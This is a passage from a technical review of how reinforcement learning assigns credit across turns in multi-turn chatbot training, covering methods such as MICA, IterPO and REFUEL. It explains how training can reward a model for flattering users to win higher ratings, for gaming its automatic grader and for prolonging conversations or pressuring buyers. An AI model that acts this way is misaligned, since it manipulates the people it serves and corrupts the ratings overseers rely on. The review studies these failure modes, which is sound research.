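Here V and Q predict the score of the whole conversation. The first bracket measures how good a position the earlier turns created, the second is the true advantage of this reply, and the third is luck in what came afterwards. In the FLATTER conversation, the charmed user gives any second reply 0.9, so V and Q are both 1.5, the last two brackets are zero, and the second reply's entire +0.23 comes from the opening.

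Luck can also count against a good turn. If the model asks the clarifying question but then gets the edit wrong, the conversation might total 0.6, and training would discourage asking the question.

Li and colleagues conclude that the shared advantage can push a reply in the wrong direction. This can happen in a single update, but most of the error averages out over many conversations, because any second reply the model might give after FLATTER inherits the same +0.23. The main problem is noise, which grows with the length of the conversation. If ten turns contribute equally and independently to the score, nine tenths of the variation in each reply's multiplier comes from the other nine turns. Methods such as *MICA* (2026), designed for emotional-support conversations, reduce this problem by giving each turn its own advantage.

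The model would still learn to flatter under more precise credit assignment. The flattering opening caused the higher second rating, so even a perfect method would reinforce it. Such a method would only stop rewarding the poor advice that happened to follow.

### Training a grader to read whole conversations

Few people want to read and compare thousands of long chats, so developers usually train a reward model to do it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets are limited for this purpose because they mostly contain single-turn examples, or pairs of longer conversations that are identical until the final reply.

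If the two conversations in each training pair differ only in the last reply, the reward model never has to distinguish a good first turn from a bad one. It may learn little more than how to rate the final message, even though it takes the whole conversation as input and gives it a single score.

MUSIC generates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. It takes the first part of an existing conversation and continues it in two branches, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. In one branch, the assistant answers normally. In the other, the program alters each user message before it reaches the assistant, so that the reply is a little unhelpful or inconsistent. The transcript keeps the original user message, and the reward model is trained to prefer the normal branch.

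Li and colleagues trained one Gemma-2-9B reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on those plus 31,000 MUSIC pairs. They then used each to guide a chatbot. At each of three turns, the chatbot wrote two, four or eight candidate replies and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently chose the conversations guided by the MUSIC model, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also produced the MUSIC pairs, which may have helped the MUSIC model in this comparison.

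The MUSIC pairs leave out the case that matters most for influence, where a pleasant early reply leads to worse help later. A grader would need such pairs to recognize FLATTER. In the MUSIC pairs, the program lowers the quality of every new reply in the worse branch, so a grader could do well by rating each reply separately and adding up the ratings.

Some faults show up only across turns. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a role-playing chatbot that ends every message to a distressed user with a question. Each message looks attentive on its own, but together they form a mechanical pattern. The paper's grader therefore reads the whole session against a list of behaviours, adding points for each good one that occurs and subtracting points for each bad one, such as repetitive loops or gradual loss of character.

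To test the grader, three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five chatbots and rated them. On interactive ability, the grader put 83% of pairs of chatbots in the same order as the annotators. Without the list of behaviours, agreement fell to 73%. When Zhang and colleagues also switched to scoring turn by turn, it fell to 20%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The turn-by-turn grader seems to have given higher scores to the habits that people disliked over a long session. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only five chatbots and eight characters.

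### Comparing ten turns at a time

Zhang and colleagues also train on ten-turn segments, a middle option between comparing single replies and comparing entire conversations. Two chatbots each continue the same history for ten turns with a simulated user, the grader picks the better continuation, and the next round starts from there. Five rounds produce a 50-turn conversation and a set of winning and losing segments.

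Their method, Direct Session Preference Optimization (DSPO), applies direct preference optimization to these segments. It raises the probability of all the chatbot's replies in the winning segment relative to those in the losing one, and excludes the simulated user's words from the calculation. A reply gets credit only for effects within its own segment, so the horizon shrinks from nine later turns for the first reply to none for the tenth. The second method, GSRPO, is GRPO with one advantage for each ten-turn session.

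Both methods have turn-level counterparts that start from the same 32-billion-parameter model, so the comparison is unusually direct. The table gives the average ratings from human annotators and from the automatic grader.

| Training method | Unit of reward | Human rating | Automatic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Turn | 3.22 | 4.17 |
| DSPO | Ten-turn segment | 3.37 | 4.28 |
| GRPO | Turn | 3.34 | 4.30 |
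| GSRPO | Ten-turn session | 3.35 | 4.46 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that session-level training is consistently better. The human ratings support this for the preference-based methods but hardly at all for GRPO, where the difference is 0.01. GSRPO raised the rating for interactive ability from 3.20 to 3.39 but lowered the rating for human-likeness from 3.32 to 3.25. The overall gain was much larger in the scores from the automatic grader, which had supplied the training reward, than in the human ratings. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had partly learned to satisfy the grader.

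### Simulated users and real people

Training on whole conversations usually requires a simulated user, because the developer needs thousands of new conversations with the current model. The simulated user's behavior then determines which strategies score well over several turns. If the simulated user gives in easily or never gets annoyed, the model learns strategies that work on that kind of person.

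In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users differ from real people. They recruited 451 participants to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The customer-service agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

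Real customers' messages were short 29% of the time and polite 15.3% of the time, compared with 1% and 49% for customers simulated by GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. When something went wrong, they tended to try another approach quietly, where a person might complain. On an overall scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

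The simulators' ratings were also inaccurate. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance 18% of the scale higher than participants did. An automatic check of the final database record was no better at predicting the customer's view, since participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues used one agent and asked people to act out assigned roles, so the results may not apply to ordinary chats. They also tested agents without training them.

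Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with different simulated users and kept the rest of the setup the same. Each assistant started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and was trained using GRPO, with one score per conversation from two judge models. In the simplest version, the simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a user. In another, it was the same language model fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

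Training with the instructed simulator raised the assistant's score on the training measure, in conversations with that simulator, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The team also asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the instructed simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of choices, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% of choices, and to the one trained with the instructed simulator in 57.3%.

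A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but did not make the instructed one a significantly better training partner. Evidently, writing more fluently doesn't make a simulator behave more like a person. Better instructions helped somewhat. Assistants improved on WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations, when the simulated conversation began with a real user's message, and improved further when the simulator was given a personality, such as that of an impatient user. They still did worse than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

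Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant one response at a time, on fixed histories from real conversations, with the same judges and algorithm. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained on whole conversations with instructed simulators, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons. It won 49.3% against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, roughly a tie. Training on whole conversations with an unrealistic simulated user was therefore worse than training on single responses to real histories.

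WildBench tests a single reply to a fixed history, which suits per-response training and gives no credit for a question that helps later in the conversation. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on single responses. This is some evidence for training over a longer horizon, but the conversations were simulated and scored by the same judges used in training. The study with real people did not include the assistant trained on single responses.

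## Scoring each turn and counting later turns

A developer can score every turn separately and still reinforce a response for what happens later, by crediting it with its own score plus all the scores that follow. The optimization horizon then reaches the end of the conversation, so training still favors flattery in the cover-letter example when γ is 1.

### Reward-to-go

The return from a turn is also called the reward-to-go. The training program calculates returns backwards from the last turn, whose return is just its own reward. Each earlier turn's return is its own reward plus γ times the next turn's return. If four turns score 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 and γ is 1, their returns are 1.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8. A single score for the conversation would give all four responses 1.6.

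This removes the least noise for the opening responses, which have the most later turns to influence. If ten turns again contribute equally and independently to the total, the first response's multiplier still includes all ten contributions, but the last one's includes only its own. The multipliers include an average of 5.5 contributions instead of 10, so their average variance falls by 45%.

Developers often set the discount slightly below 1. *MICA* uses γ = 0.95 per turn, so the first response gets credit for 49% of the last turn's reward in a 15-turn conversation and 23% in a 30-turn conversation. Training therefore gives a response's distant effects less weight but still rewards them.

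### What to compare a turn with

The baseline for each turn can come from a critic, as in the method of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*. The simplest advantage estimate compares two successive predictions:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 before a response, the response earns 0.3, and the critic then predicts 0.7 for the rest of the conversation. With γ = 1, the response did 0.2 better than expected. A common refinement, generalized advantage estimation, adds in the later surprises:

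Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the actual later rewards and how much on the critic's predictions. A separate setting, γ, controls how much later rewards count. At λ = 0 the program ignores the actual later rewards, but V(hₜ₊₁) still contains a prediction of them. Once the critic has learned that flattered users give high ratings, a compliment gets credit for those ratings immediately unless γ = 0.

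Critics are hard to train on long conversations, so many methods don't use them. Instead, they generate several conversations from the same opening message and compare the returns at the same turn number. But by turn 2 the conversations have different histories. In the cover-letter example, the second replies earn 0.3 after ANSWER, 0.9 after ASK and 0.9 after FLATTER, for an average of 0.7. The poor advice after the flattery has a true advantage of zero, but this comparison gives it +0.2, the same as the tailored edit.

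Li and colleagues, who developed RTPO, calculate the size of this error. In a group of G conversations it is

(G − 1)/G × (V(h) − μ)

where V(h) is the expected result from this reply's own history and μ is the average over all histories. With four conversations, the reply gets credit for three quarters of the head start it inherited. Like the error from a shared advantage, this one mostly averages out over many updates. The conversations that last until turn 20 may also be an unusual group, for instance those in which the user is still unhappy.

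A sound comparison needs several replies to the same history. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that samples G responses at every turn except the last, so a task with K turns requires G^(K−1) complete runs. Two turns require no more runs than ordinary GRPO, but 15 turns with four responses per turn would require about 268 million runs for a single prompt.

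RTPO reduces the computation by generating one complete run and then going back to each of its turns. From each turn, it writes G − 1 alternative responses and continues each one to the end. For 15 turns and G = 4, this takes 375 generated turns, compared with 60 for four ordinary runs. RTPO also has to train the turns in reverse order, starting with the last, so that every alternative continues with the improved later behavior. The method suits software tools, which a program can restore to a saved state. A developer can also restore a simulated user, but not a real person, who would remember the later turns.

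### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Turn rewards can also change what the model learns to do. If a developer gives a small bonus for every clarifying question, the model may learn to keep asking questions indefinitely. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of bonus that avoids this, based on differences in a potential, which is a score assigned to each state. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result, saying that such bonuses give more frequent feedback and, under standard assumptions, preserve the original objective.

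The potential Φ(h) is a number that the developer assigns to each history, usually a guess at how promising it is. The bonus for turn t is

Fₜ = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)

Adding up the discounted bonuses from turn t onward gives

[γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)] + [γ²Φ(hₜ₊₂) − γΦ(hₜ₊₁)] + … = −Φ(hₜ)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, which mathematicians call telescoping. The last term disappears if the developer sets Φ to zero when the conversation ends. The return with bonuses is therefore Gₜ − Φ(hₜ). The history hₜ is fixed before the model responds, so subtracting Φ(hₜ) lowers the return of every possible response equally and doesn't change which is best. The Q-function and the value both fall by Φ(hₜ), so the advantage is unchanged.

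The result holds even when Φ is poorly chosen. Suppose the cover-letter conversation has three turns, and only the finished letter earns a reward. A careful grader gives the letter 0.8 if the model opened with ASK and 0.2 if it opened with FLATTER. The developer uses the user's mood as the potential Φ, with γ = 1.

| | ASK | FLATTER |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for turns 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
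| Φ at the start and after each turn | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| Bonuses for turns 1, 2, 3 | −0.2, +0.3, −0.6 | +0.4, 0, −0.9 |
| Rewards plus bonuses | −0.2, +0.3, +0.2 | +0.4, 0, −0.7 |
| Return from turn 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Both returns are 0.5 lower than without the bonuses, and ASK's return is still 0.6 higher. Flattery earns 0.4 at the first turn, but the later bonuses cancel that gain.

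The guarantee depends on counting those later turns. If the developer keeps these bonuses but trains each response only on its immediate score, FLATTER's opening scores +0.4 and ASK's scores −0.2. The model then learns to flatter, even though the final grader is accurate and the training is nominally myopic.

A good potential speeds up learning by assigning credit to the turn that earned it. If Φ equals the true value V, the reward plus the bonus is exactly δₜ, the one-step advantage. Training on δₜ alone would reinforce a response for the later rewards the potential predicts. So a developer who sets γ to 0 also needs to check whether the turn rewards already include a forecast of later turns, as they do when they come from a learned Q-function.

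### MICA and emotional support

*MICA* trains a model to comfort a simulated user over many turns. After each response, a judge model updates three numbers that represent the user's unmet needs to be understood, to be comforted and to feel able to act. The turn's reward is how much closer these numbers moved to the point where all three needs are met.

If the distance goes from 10 to 8, stays at 8, then drops to 3, the rewards are 2, 0 and 5. With γ = 0.95 the returns are about 6.5, 4.8 and 5. The second response made no visible progress but gets credit for the third turn, which it may have made possible.

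MICA borrows the use of differences from potential-based shaping but makes them the whole reward. Without discounting, they add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the judge's measure of need defines what the model is trained to achieve. The 1999 guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't protect against errors in that measure.

Rewarding the change in distance still worked much better than rewarding the distance itself, which mostly reflects earlier turns. On EMPA, a test of long emotional-support conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 when rewarded for the change and 18.2 when rewarded for the distance, with immediate rewards normalized over the whole group in both cases.

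The method combines two advantages:

A = α × (Gₜ − mean of Gₜ) / SD of Gₜ + (1 − α) × (rₜ − mean of r) / SD of r

SD stands for standard deviation. The program generates four conversations from each scenario. The first term compares returns at the same turn number, because the average return changes as a conversation goes on. The second compares immediate rewards across every turn of all four conversations, because these rewards showed no such trend. Since the conversations diverge from the first turn, both terms compare responses to different histories, which MICA's developers accept as a practical compromise.

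With α = 0.5, the chosen setting, half of the advantage is myopic, so later turns count for less than they would under the discount alone. Suppose returns vary three times as much as immediate rewards, which is plausible because each return adds up many of them. A response's own reward then has a weight of 0.67 and the next turn's reward has a weight of 0.16. The ratio is about a quarter, whereas the discount alone would make it 0.95.

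The comparison methods used the same rewards, base models and number of training conversations. GRPO summed each conversation's turn rewards into one score. A version of REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a critic, used only the immediate rewards. The table gives scores on EMPA.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, one score per conversation | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
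| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Training on immediate rewards alone worked better than training on the conversation score for every model, and accounted for 41% to 74% of MICA's lead over GRPO. So most of the benefit for the smallest model, and a good part of it for the others, came from scoring each turn separately rather than from counting later turns.

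A closer comparison used MICA's own code with only one of the two terms switched on. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with immediate rewards, 54.5 with returns and 58.2 with both. Qwen3-8B scored 38.5 with immediate rewards, 36.1 with returns and 41.5 with both. (Another table in the paper gives 34.0 instead of 36.1, which doesn't change the order.) Neither horizon alone was better for both models, and since the two terms also use different baselines, horizon may not explain the whole difference.

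Qwen3-235B acted as both user and judge in training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled both roles in testing, so no person took part in these conversations. Because the test used a different judge, its scores do not merely reflect fitting to the training judge. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points.

Giving more weight to returns also made the conversations longer. As α rose from 0 to 1, the average test conversation with Qwen2.5-7B grew from 26.9 to 32.3 turns. The model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 test cases at α = 0, 9.0 at α = 0.5 and 8.4 at α = 1. Results varied much less between runs at the two higher settings. MICA's developers see the longer conversations as desirable, because support takes time and a short-sighted response might end the conversation too soon. That may be right, but conversations at α = 1 were 20%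 longer than at α = 0 with hardly more successes, which could equally mean that the model had learned to keep the user talking.

A sample conversation in the paper makes the second explanation plausible. The user has learned to parallel park, and the model praises her for twelve turns as she recalls a harsh driving instructor, childhood bicycle falls and a school choir. The judge gives eleven of the twelve replies the same score, one point on each of the three needs. With scores like these, the twelfth compliment earns about as much as the first. Crediting each reply with later rewards therefore favors replies that draw out another story, at least until the measured need reaches zero.

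### Getting turn rewards from a final score

Many conversations have no natural score for each turn. A tutor can check the student's final answer but will find it hard to tell how much the third hint helped. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to work out turn scores from final outcomes alone in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*.

The reward model starts as a copy of the dialogue model. Each token's score is

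β × log( probability under the reward model / probability under a fixed reference model )

where β is a scaling constant. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these scores over a whole conversation, passed through the function σ, predicts the final outcome. Nobody labels individual turns. The sum over the tokens of one response then serves as that turn's reward. Individual token scores jumped around from one training step to the next, while the ranking of turns settled quickly. In one tutoring conversation the first response, which cleared up an ambiguity, ranked highest from training step 20 onward.

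The size of these scores drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide up the final outcome R. Turn k gets R times its share:

wₖ = exp(sₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/η)

Here sₖ is the turn's learned score and η controls how unequal the shares are. With η = 1 and an outcome of 0.9, three turns with learned scores of 2, 1 and 0 get rewards of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.08.

How training uses these rewards depends on the algorithm. The GRPO version compares each turn's share with the shares at the same turn number in other conversations, without adding the shares of later turns. The version based on RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others, does the same. This is formally a horizon of one turn, but every share is a fraction of the final outcome, so an opening that leads to a better ending still earns more unless its fraction shrinks.

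The PPO version does add later shares to each turn's own share. With no discount, the returns in the example are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.08. The first turn gets credit for the entire outcome whatever its share, which partly undoes the division of credit among turns.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a larger Qwen model playing the user. In math tutoring, the user revealed the problem gradually. In document writing, the score was the draft's overlap with a target text. In medical consultation, a judge graded the diagnosis and advice. The table gives results for RLOO.

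| How training divided the final score | Math accuracy (%) | Writing overlap | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Full score to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned shares (Norm-ITPO) | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Random shares did about as well as giving every turn the full score, so the gain from learned shares seems to come from dividing credit better among the turns. The PPO version of Norm-ITPO did slightly better on writing, at 45.2, but worse on math and medicine, at 27.2 and 62.4. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to the difficulty of training a critic, so those results are not evidence against counting later turns.

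The team also asked three experts to pick the best and worst response in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, where random picks would match about 16. But the experts judged the responses' quality, and a response can be good without causing the outcome. FLATTER, by contrast, is a poor response that causes a high rating, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give it a large share.

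### Evidence from tool-using agents

Most measurements of turn-level credit come from agents that search for information, solve puzzles or act in simulated worlds, rather than from dialogue. Flattery doesn't change what a search engine returns, so these experiments show whether better credit assignment helps a model finish a task, but reveal little about influence on people.

In a two-turn search task, Wei and colleagues' model gave exactly correct answers 50.1% of the time when they credited the search and the answer separately, and 33.5% when they merged the same rewards into one score. The gain was smaller across seven question-answering datasets with up to four turns, where PPO averaged 44.7% with turn rewards and 43.2% with a reward for only the final outcome.

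They also cut each run into separate turns and trained every turn on its own reward, which lowered accuracy to 29.3%. The agent often scored well on the intermediate steps and then gave a wrong answer, as one would expect when training on a turn ignores later rewards. But cutting up the runs also lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when the final outcome was the only reward, so something besides the missing later scores did harm.

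RTPO averaged 61.7 across eight math and search benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for GRPO. Part of that gain came from a separate fix that gives the model the same context in training as it had when it generated the text. When Li and colleagues removed this advantage by giving every method the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four math benchmarks and the next-best method averaged 78.2%.

The gains from a turn-level critic depend on the task. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Chen and colleagues found that PPO completed 40.6% with a token-level critic and 50.7% with a turn-level one. VETTA, which combines both critics, reached 52.2%. In a simulated online shop, the token-level critic outperformed the turn-level one.

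TRACE comes closest to directly testing how many later turns to count. It rewards each tool call for making the correct answer more probable according to a frozen language model. The reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the remaining gap shrank, so halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last gaps, so a pointless extra search adds nothing to the total. A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so each tool call also gets credit for the rewards of the next few calls.

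Tao and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 over four search benchmarks with their method, compared with 29.5 with GRPO. They also varied how many later tool calls counted, using one of the benchmarks. The model scored 30.0 without any turn credit, 34.7 and 35.6 at moderate settings, and 28.9 at the longest. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop at the longest setting is larger than the gap between the two moderate settings. They suggest that the longest setting credited a tool call for later progress that had little to do with it.

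## Scoring a turn by its predicted or simulated future

A developer can include a forecast of what follows in each response's score, which accounts for later turns without passing their scores back during training. The forecast can come from a Q-function or from simulating the rest of the conversation. Training then handles one response at a time, as in per-response training, but the optimization horizon can extend to the end of the conversation.

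### A Q-function in place of the reward model

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind developed at Meta. The method was called Iterative PPO when it first appeared in November 2025, then Iterative GRPO in a later version, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, which tested it on conversations modelled on sales. It is now called IterPO.

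In each round, the current model talks to users, and the developer saves the complete conversations and their outcomes. The developer then calculates the return from every turn and trains a second model, the Q-function, to predict that return from the history and the response. This is ordinary reward-model training with the return as the label. Finally, the developer runs GRPO on single responses to stored histories, using the Q-function to score eight responses per history without any user replies.

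The method suits a company that has records of real conversations but can't have real users talk to the model during training. Jiang and colleagues propose collecting the conversations and tracking outcomes such as purchases through A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product for days or weeks.

In the cover-letter example with γ = 1, a Q-function fitted to the logs gives ANSWER 1.0, ASK 1.3 and FLATTER 1.5. One-turn training on those scores selects FLATTER. The same program would select ANSWER if its reward model were fitted to immediate ratings. The horizon therefore depends on how the developer calculated the labels for the reward model. Someone who inspected only the reinforcement learning code could easily conclude that the training was myopic, because they would find one prompt, one response and one score in both cases.

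A Q-function also depends on which model continues the conversation. Suppose the current model asks about the job but then writes a good edit only half the time, earning 0.9 when the edit is good and 0.3 when it isn't. ASK is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, no more than ANSWER. If training improves the edits, asking will have a higher return in the next round's logs, which is one reason to repeat the procedure.

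*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a model this way, using a Q-function for whole responses in place of the reward model in token-level training. It trains the Q-function by bootstrapping, with the current reward plus γ times the predicted value of the next history as the target instead of the actual return. This lets ArCHer reuse conversations from earlier versions of the model, which PPO discards. In a game where the model had to find a hidden word within twenty yes-or-no questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. IterPO uses a simpler procedure that fits each new Q-function to the actual returns from the latest round, so it does not reuse earlier conversations.

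### Why one-turn updates improve whole conversations

The justification for IterPO is a classical result called the policy improvement theorem. Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and Qπ and Vπ the Q-function and value when the old policy continues the conversation. Suppose that after every possible history h, the new policy's responses score at least as well on average as the old policy's:

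E[ Qπ(h, a) ], with a from π′ ≥ E[ Qπ(h, a) ], with a from π

Then the new policy's expected return over the whole conversation is at least as high as the old policy's.

Replacing the old model with the new one a turn at a time shows why. If the new model writes the opening and the old model writes everything else, the expected return can't fall, because the condition guarantees this for the first history. If the new model also writes the second response, the expected return again can't fall, because the condition also holds for the second history. After the last replacement, the new model writes every response, and the expected return is still at least as high as the old model's.

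Jiang and colleagues prove the theorem with an identity called the performance difference lemma. For a conversation that starts at h₁, it can be written as

Vπ′(h₁) − Vπ(h₁) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ( Qπ(hₜ, aₜ) − Vπ(hₜ) ) ], with the conversation written by π′

Each term in the sum is the old policy's advantage for a response that the new policy chose. The condition makes every term's average zero or positive, so the average total is too. Improving each response separately therefore improves the long-run objective, provided the scores come from the right Q-function.

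The condition covers every history, including ones only the new model would produce. The logs contain the old model's histories, so the Q-function may be wrong about the others. It may also be wrong about responses that are rare in the logs. For example, if the old model nearly always answers immediately, the logs contain few examples of what happens after it asks a question. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary the tone, length and other traits of its responses during data collection, but the logs would then come from a different policy, and the returns would need to be corrected.

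They also show that if the learned Q-function is never wrong by more than ε, and training finds the best response according to it, the expected return can fall by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 20ε, so small errors in scoring single turns could in the worst case add up to a large drop.

### Six negotiations, with and without later turns

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games, including haggling over a second-hand item, dividing books, hats and balls, and agreeing on a job offer. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, for both sides but trained only one. Each of the four training rounds used 400 conversations of up to ten turns, and the only reward was the value of the final deal, or zero if there was none.

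One comparison method used the same code and settings but calculated returns with γ = 0 instead of 0.9, so its Q-function predicted only the current turn's reward. The table gives average scores on new scenarios. Each score is the value of the deal, reduced by 10% for every turn it took to reach.

| Game | Before training | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 (IterPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price of one item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
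| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview (five issues) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (five issues) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Myopic training achieved nearly all of IterPO's gain on Craigslist and at least as much on CaSiNo, but only about a third of it on Deal or No Deal and Job Interview. It makes sense that the horizon matters more when a good deal requires learning what the other side wants. With three training runs per method, however, only the difference on Alliance clearly exceeds the variation between runs, though the difference on Deal or No Deal comes close.

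Even in the myopic version, a turn's reward depended on the other negotiator's next message, so an offer that was accepted immediately got full credit at γ = 0. A chatbot trained to maximize immediate purchases could learn high-pressure selling in the same way, because setting the discount factor to zero removes only the incentive to prepare a sale over several turns.

IterPO scored highest in five of the six games. On CaSiNo, it scored lower than ArCHer (0.53) and a method (0.54) that reinforces every reply in conversations that ended in agreement and discourages every reply in the others. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, IterPO had a clear lead only on Job Interview and Alliance. The untrained Llama model scored 0.02 on CaSiNo, which left few successful deals to learn from, and IterPO raised the score only to 0.06.

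Training also changed how the model bargained. By the fourth round, conversations in most games lasted three to five turns, and the deals were better even without the penalty for delay. In Deal or No Deal, the model revealed what the items were worth to it in 57% of conversations, down from 71%, and used information from the other side in 91%, up from 83%. As the recruiter in Job Interview, it revealed its priorities in 11% of conversations, down from 25%. Nobody told the model to hide this information or directly rewarded it for doing so.

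Those habits are normal in bargaining, and some of the deals were good for both sides, but the habits show that training on single responses can teach a strategy that brings gains over several turns. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison only for IterPO, so it doesn't establish that the γ = 0 model would have kept revealing its preferences.

### Two endings from one history

REFUEL, the algorithm Gao and colleagues propose to deal with covariate shift, doesn't need a separate Q-function. The current model talks to a simulated user until a randomly chosen turn, then writes two responses to the same history. Both conversations continue to the end, with the current model writing the later responses, and a reward model scores each finished conversation.

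When two conversations branch with different responses, the final score of each is a noisy but unbiased estimate of its response's Q-value, so the difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. With ANSWER and FLATTER as the two responses, the scores would be 1.0 and 1.5, a difference of 0.5.

REFUEL turns that difference into an update using a known formula. If training aims to raise the Q-value while staying close to the current policy πₙ, the best new policy is

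πₙ₊₁(a | h) = πₙ(a | h) × exp(η Qₙ(h, a)) / Z(h)

where η is again the step size and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would require adding up over every response the model could give. But it is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the formula compares them:

(1/η) × [ log( πₙ₊₁(a | h) / πₙ(a | h) ) − log( πₙ₊₁(a′ | h) / πₙ(a′ | h) ) ] = Qₙ(h, a) − Qₙ(h, a′)

Training adjusts the new policy until the left side matches the observed score difference as closely as possible. With η = 1 and a difference of 0.5, the target ratio of FLATTER's probability to ANSWER's is about 1.65 times its old value. The update applies only to the two branching responses, although the scores cover both conversations to the end.

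Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy whose conversations and responses the training data cover. The shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training rounds, down to a limit set by how accurately the model fits the differences. The guarantee doesn't apply to strategies the model never tries.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. It also comes close to separating two choices that usually change together: who wrote the earlier turns, and whether later turns count. All four versions in the table use the same kind of update, and the figures show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original.

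| Earlier turns written by | Later turns count? | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | No | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Model in training | No | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Another model | Yes | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model in training (REFUEL) | Yes | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Either change alone added about 2.7 points to the average, and both together added 5.1. The two versions that did not account for later turns were also trained on only the final response of each conversation, so part of the gain from accounting for later turns may come from training on more turns. With 500 test conversations, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about two points.

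REFUEL's first responses did worse than those of the version trained on another model's histories without later turns, but its later responses did much better. At turns 4 and 5 it also won more often than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which did better at turns 1 to 3 and had a higher average win rate, 61.2%.

In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. REFUEL had a win rate of 79.6% on one dataset, compared with 73.4% for the version that trained on its own histories but ignored later turns. On a set of Anthropic chats, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. The model could not have gained this advantage by steering the user, so counting later turns can help simply because a model's own responses have to fit together. The version that counted later turns but started from another model's histories had a win rate of only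 34.4% on the first dataset.

### Simulating ahead from each response

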